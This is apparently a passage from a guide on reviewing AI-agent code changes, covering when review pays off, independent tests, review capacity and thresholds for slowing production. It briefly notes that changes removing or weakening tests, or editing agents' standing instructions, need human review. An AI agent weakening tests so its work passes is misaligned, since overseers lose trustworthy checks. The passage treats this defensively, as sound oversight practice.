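*C* depends on how easily a mistake can be reversed and how quickly someone notices it. Suppose a mistake in gift-card refunds causes five hours of customer complaints a day and takes 20 hours to fix. If an alarm reveals it within two days, the total is 30 hours, and the team can skip review even for a flagged change of this kind. If nobody notices for a year, the total is more than 1,800 hours, and review is worthwhile even for an unflagged change. A better alarm may therefore do more good than another reviewer. When the harm is permanent, as with leaked addresses or money sent to a criminal, a person should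 review the change whatever its score. The team should also limit the damage, for example by releasing the change to a few customers first.

Good tests lower *p*, but only tests that whoever wrote the change did not write or alter should count. StrongDM's separate scenarios are a sensible way to meet this condition. OWASP's useful list of files that deserve special scrutiny includes build scripts, release settings and agents' standing instructions, because a small edit to them can affect everything that follows. A person should review changes to those files and any change that removes or weakens a test.

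A team that hasn't measured *d* doesn't know what its reviews achieve. It can still let changes through without human review if any harm would show quickly and be easy to undo. For the rest, it should keep the existing reviews until it has measured *d* for its people, using planted defects, and for its AI reviewer, using old escaped defects. A low *d* is a reason to improve the review or replace it with something that works better.

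The formula leaves out what people learn by reviewing. A team that lets a whole class of changes through without review should still read a random sample of them, partly so that someone knows the code when it breaks.

### When to slow production

The number of changes that need a person sets a limit on total production. If reviewers can check μ (mu) changes a month, the organisation wants utilisation ρ, and a share *s* of all changes needs human review, it can produce at most

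N = ρμ / s

With capacity for 1,000 reviews a month and a tenth of changes flagged, 10,000 changes a month put utilisation at exactly 1. Reviewers could in theory check every flagged change, but any burst of work would leave a backlog they never had time to clear. To keep utilisation at 0.8, the organisation should either cut production to 8,000 changes a month or keep producing 10,000 and flag only 8% of them. If its agents move into riskier code and the flagged share rises to 20%, the limit falls to 4,000 changes a month.

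It should also decide in advance what will make it slow down. Reasonable levels for the invented organisation, producing 8,000 changes a month, might be these:

| Measure | Slow production when | Why that level |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes open | More than 200 | By Little's law, 800 a month with 200 open means about a week each |
| Human coverage of changes that require review | Below 100% in any week | The team has already decided that these need a person |
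| Median review time per changed line, for similar changes | Below half of its earlier level | Reviewers are probably skimming |
| Planted defects found, out of the last 100 | Fewer than 40 | If the true rate is still 50%, this happens by chance about 2% of the time |

Agreeing on the numbers early matters more than their exact values, because once a backlog exists, everyone has a reason to approve faster. At Microsoft, 42% of respondents felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before, while 13% felt it less often. One interviewee complained that leaders assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes and don't count the time needed for review. If the company that set out to double its output had also set a minimum of, say, 80% for human review, someone would have had to decide whether to accept the fall to 68%.

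A team can slow production by lowering each developer's limit on open changes, for example from three to two, or by pausing agents' optional work, such as tidying old code, while bug fixes continue. The developers who would have supervised that work can review instead. Preventing unwanted work from starting is better still. Debian expects anyone planning large-scale automated changes to seek agreement first, so that reviewers don't have to reject hundreds of finished changes.

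Production should return to normal only when the queue is well below the limit, perhaps at 100 open changes. Otherwise the organisation will switch between slowed and normal production every few days. Someone specific should be responsible for deciding to slow down, other than the manager with a target for merged changes.
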